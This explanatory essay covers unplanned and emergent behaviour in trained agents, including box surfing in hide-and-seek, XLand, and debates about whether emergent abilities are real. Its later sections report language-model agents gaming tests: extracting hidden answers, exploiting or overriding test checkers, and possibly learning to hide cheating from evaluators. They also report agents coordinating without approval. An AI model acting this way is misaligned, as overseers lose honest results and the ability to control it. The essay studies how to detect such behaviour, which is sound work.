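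*METTA* (2026) bears more directly on whether agents explore systematically. On long tasks with rare rewards, an earlier Transformer-based agent tended to repeat similar exploration, much as AdA kept taking the left path. METTA, a method with longer-lasting memory, succeeded far more often on these tasks. On types of simulated robot-arm tasks absent from training, its success rate was up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of the comparison methods. Better memory probably helps agents avoid repeating failed attempts, but a higher success rate could also come from making better use of successful ones.

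## Whether unplanned behaviours can be foreseen

Anyone who knew how DeepMind trained AdA could have predicted that it would experiment, but nobody predicted that seekers in hide-and-seek would ride on boxes. Designers can be wrong about whether a strategy is possible in the environment, whether training will find it, and when it will appear.

| Behaviour | Did the designers know it was possible? | Did they expect training to find it? | When it appeared |
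|---|---|---|---|
| Forts | Yes | Yes | About 25 million episodes |
| Ramp use and ramp defence | Yes | Yes | About 100 and 110 million episodes |
| Box surfing | No | No | About 380 million episodes |
| Locking every box | Yes | No, because they did not expect surfing | About 70 million episodes after surfing |
| Trapping the seekers in the food-protection game | Yes | No, they expected a large fort | About 70 billion samples |
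| XLand: ramp made from a slab | Yes, they wrote tasks that needed one | Not stated | Not stated |
| XLand: rearranging objects until they fit the goal | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| XLand: leaving a disputed sphere alone | Yes | Yes, as a hypothesis | Gradually, over 13 checkpoints |

### What the designers could have known

The environment alone determines whether a strategy is possible, so designers can check this before training. They could have found box surfing this way, but not the trap.

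It is hard to predict which behaviours training will produce. Designers sometimes expect behaviours that never appear and fail to foresee others that do. OpenAI's researchers expected a large fort in the food-protection game, but it never appeared. DeepMind's researchers wrote XLand tasks that an agent could solve by building several ramps, but their agent never scored on them.

Stooke and colleagues suspected that agents would learn to avoid conflict as training went on, and they built the game with the two spheres to test this. This one prediction came true, but it covered only the direction of the trend. They don't list any guesses that turned out to be wrong, so we can't tell how often such predictions succeed.

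A good prediction also has to take account of what agents already tend to do. In another XLand case study, an agent had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube, without the black and yellow cubes being near each other. The solution is simply a line with the purple cube in the middle, but very few physical arrangements qualify. Suppose the cubes land at random in a room 20 metres square, and "near" means within a metre. Ignoring the walls and the size of the cubes, the chance of success is about

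$$\left(\frac{\pi}{400}\right)^2\times0.41\approx0.000025,$$

or one in 39,000. The squared term is the chance that the black and yellow cubes both land near the purple one, and 0.41 is the chance that they are then more than a metre from each other.

The agent succeeded, although a designer who did this calculation would have expected it to fail. It began by bringing the cubes together, which left only the easy part. About ten seconds into the episode, with the black and yellow cubes too close together, it looked at the cubes and started moving them around. It kept doing this until about 50 seconds, when it happened on a correct arrangement, looked at it and stopped. If each reshuffle has a 41 per cent chance of working, an agent needs only two or three on average. Stooke and colleagues suggest that moving objects around until an arrangement works is a general fallback for tasks the agent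 cannot solve straight away.

Timing was even harder to predict. In the full hide-and-seek game, the gaps between new strategies were about 25, 75, 10, 270 and 70 million episodes. If the designers had stopped training once nothing new had appeared for twice the longest gap so far, they would have stopped at about 75 million episodes, before the seekers learned to use ramps and about 300 million episodes before the seekers began to surf.

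### What monitoring would have caught

Designers who can't predict a behaviour may still be able to notice it early. Tracking reward may not be enough, because reward can stay flat or fall while a skill appears, as it did when the hiders learned to lock every box.

Other summary measures can hide progress too. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues tracked participation, the share of test tasks in which an agent scored on at least one step. Participation rose only from 91 per cent after the second generation of training to 95 per cent for the final agent, while the tenth-percentile score, the level the agent exceeded on about nine tasks out of ten, rose from 23 to 82 per cent of a reference score.

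The box and ramp statistics in hide-and-seek and the probe tasks in XLand could detect only what someone had thought to measure. For example, XLand agents always had one goal per episode during training. Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode in 500 simple tasks, and the agent did almost exactly as well as when they also reset its memory at the change. Nobody would have known that the agent could handle a new goal without a memory reset if they had not tested it.

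Agents also lose some abilities during training. When Baker and colleagues tested agents from each stage of hide-and-seek on object counting, those from the running and chasing stage did far better than those from later stages. Testing only at the end of training would have missed this decline.

Watching recordings reliably reveals only common behaviours. If a strategy occurs in one episode out of 10,000, a person who watches 300 random episodes has a 97 per cent chance of never seeing it. In hide-and-seek, which ran nearly 100 million episodes a day, the agents would still use that strategy almost 10,000 times a day.

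The agent's value estimate is not a reliable warning of unplanned behaviour either. It jumped when the slab became a ramp, but there was no comparable rise when the agent solved the cube puzzle. Other activity in the network was more informative. Using data from 30,000 episodes, Stooke and colleagues could tell from this activity, with at least 80 per cent accuracy averaged over rewarding and unrewarding states, whether an agent was in a rewarding state.

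Researchers can detect a trick they did not foresee by giving agents a task that should be impossible. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of language models, uses programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests.

Researchers could have run a similar test in hide-and-seek by regularly putting trained seekers in an arena with the hiders sealed in a fort, the ramps locked at the edge and a few boxes left loose. They believed that seekers could not get in under these conditions, so any success would have shown a gap in their understanding. The test would have caught box surfing soon after it appeared, but not the trap, because the trap broke no assumption about what was possible.

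### Are sudden jumps real?

The timing of new abilities might be easier to predict if they develop gradually and only seem to appear suddenly. Researchers have argued about this mainly for language models, where an "emergent ability" usually means one that small models lack and large models have. Wei says in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models, and that trainers don't explicitly specify them. The second property is closer to what "emergent" means for hide-and-seek and XLand.

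Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce $L$ tokens (here, the digits of a sum) and gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^L$, while the average number of wrong digits is $L(1-p)$. For a five-digit answer, steady improvement in $p$ gives these results:

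| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the first row has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so it seems to have no ability.

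Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size, and larger tests showed that even the small models did better than chance. They also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

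They do not claim that every jump is an illusion, and later studies found some that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training, using continuous measures such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

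*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that fits parts of both views. Models that differ only in their random seed can split into those that learn a skill and those that don't, and the chance of learning it can change smoothly with model size. If that chance is 10 per cent for a small model, 50 per cent for a medium one and 90 per cent for a large one, researchers who train one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump. Hide-and-seek may work similarly, since Kanitscheider and Edwards found that only a fraction of runs reached the ramp stages under some conditions.

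*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a smooth underlying score can appear to jump when a test counts only results above a threshold. This applies only partly to hide-and-seek, because the game itself has a threshold. A seeker that drags a ramp to a fort but fails to climb it still can't see the hiders. Measuring how close seekers bring ramps to walls might have given early warning of ramp use, but only to someone who already suspected that ramps would matter.

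Forecasting a known skill can work in simple cases. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports 466 training runs of small networks that showed grokking, in which a network memorises its examples long before it learns to solve new ones. The researchers fixed a forecasting rule, then applied it to ten new runs with a network design they had not used before. All ten runs learned the skill within the predicted interval. This is encouraging, but a rule that is right three quarters of the time would also get all ten right in about 6 per cent of such tests.

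The same study found that alarms based on a single signal also went off in runs where the skill never appeared, and that a rule fitted to one kind of training did not work for another. The researchers also knew which skill to look for, unlike the designers of the hide-and-seek experiment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and don't know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

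### What people predicted from the two projects

In 2019, OpenAI suggested that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Baker and colleagues more cautiously called their hide-and-seek results a proof of concept, but hoped that richer environments could eventually let agents learn an unlimited number of skills relevant to people.

After reading the XLand paper in 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in an online comment that XLand was the GPT-1 of goal-directed agents, referring to OpenAI's first and fairly weak GPT language model. He expected the equivalent of GPT-3 after two more papers and a few more tenfold increases in computing power.

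Capable goal-directed agents exist in 2026, and according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. But they are built on language models, so Kokotajlo was more accurate about where the field was heading than about how it would get there. OpenAI's hope that competition in simulated worlds would produce very complex behaviour remains largely unproven.

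### Exploits by language-model agents

Agents based on language models also find strategies that their designers don't want. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, saw this when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

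| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

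The scores differ depending on whether METR counts an exploit as solving the task. Someone measuring how well seekers find hiders would likewise have to decide whether to count those that do so by box surfing.

METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, such as cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained smaller models on programming tasks in which they could rewrite the tests meant to check their work. The models began to try this without any prompting. Their first attempts failed, and they went back to solving the problems properly, but later they started cheating again and succeeded. Someone who inspected the models only during that middle period might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

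In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one programming model's rate of cheating rose from 4 per cent to 41 per cent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Models trained in the paper's environment cheated there by overriding the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, they wrote code that returned the answers to the visible tests. Training therefore seems to have strengthened a general tendency to exploit tests, so a designer who blocks the first exploit may soon face another.

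*It's Just a Small Weapon* found that training a model to follow rules or values did not prevent cheating. The paper tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public.

A second scoring program can help reveal exploits. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a flawed program to reward models for passing tests and a stricter one only to audit their solutions. If $\rho_L$ is the pass rate under the flawed program and $\rho_S$ the rate under the strict one, a growing gap,

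$$\rho_L-\rho_S,$$

suggests that models are learning to exploit the flaw. Reward alone would show only that they were passing more tests. But the strict program has weaknesses of its own, and an exploit that fools both programs leaves the gap unchanged.

Unplanned behaviour can also involve many agents at once. Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were coordinating in ways the company had not approved.

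### Recalled or discovered?

The comparison with hide-and-seek is limited because language models learn from enormous amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins, including discussions of rigged tests, software bugs and ways to cheat. A model that rewrites its tests may be recalling a known trick, whereas the seekers started from random networks and had no description of box surfing to recall.

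The model that cheated most often in *Countdown-Code* had specialised in programming before the experiment, and the paper suggests that this background made it more likely to exploit tests. This is consistent with the model recalling exploits from its earlier training, although a better programmer may also be better at discovering them.

A behaviour can also combine recall and discovery. GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned in training that hidden answers are worth looking for, but it still had to find their location in one particular task.

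Researchers could distinguish discovering an exploit from already knowing about it by controlling what models know in advance. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* does part of this. Some of its models receive a description of the testing system in their instructions, while others train on documents about it before reinforcement learning begins. Adding models that get neither would show how much this information speeds up cheating. But to show that a model had discovered an exploit, researchers would also need to know that nothing like it appeared in the model's original training text, which is very hard to establish for a large model.

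If models mostly recall exploits, designers can anticipate many of them by collecting tricks that people have already written about. Such a list made in 2019 would probably not have included box surfing.
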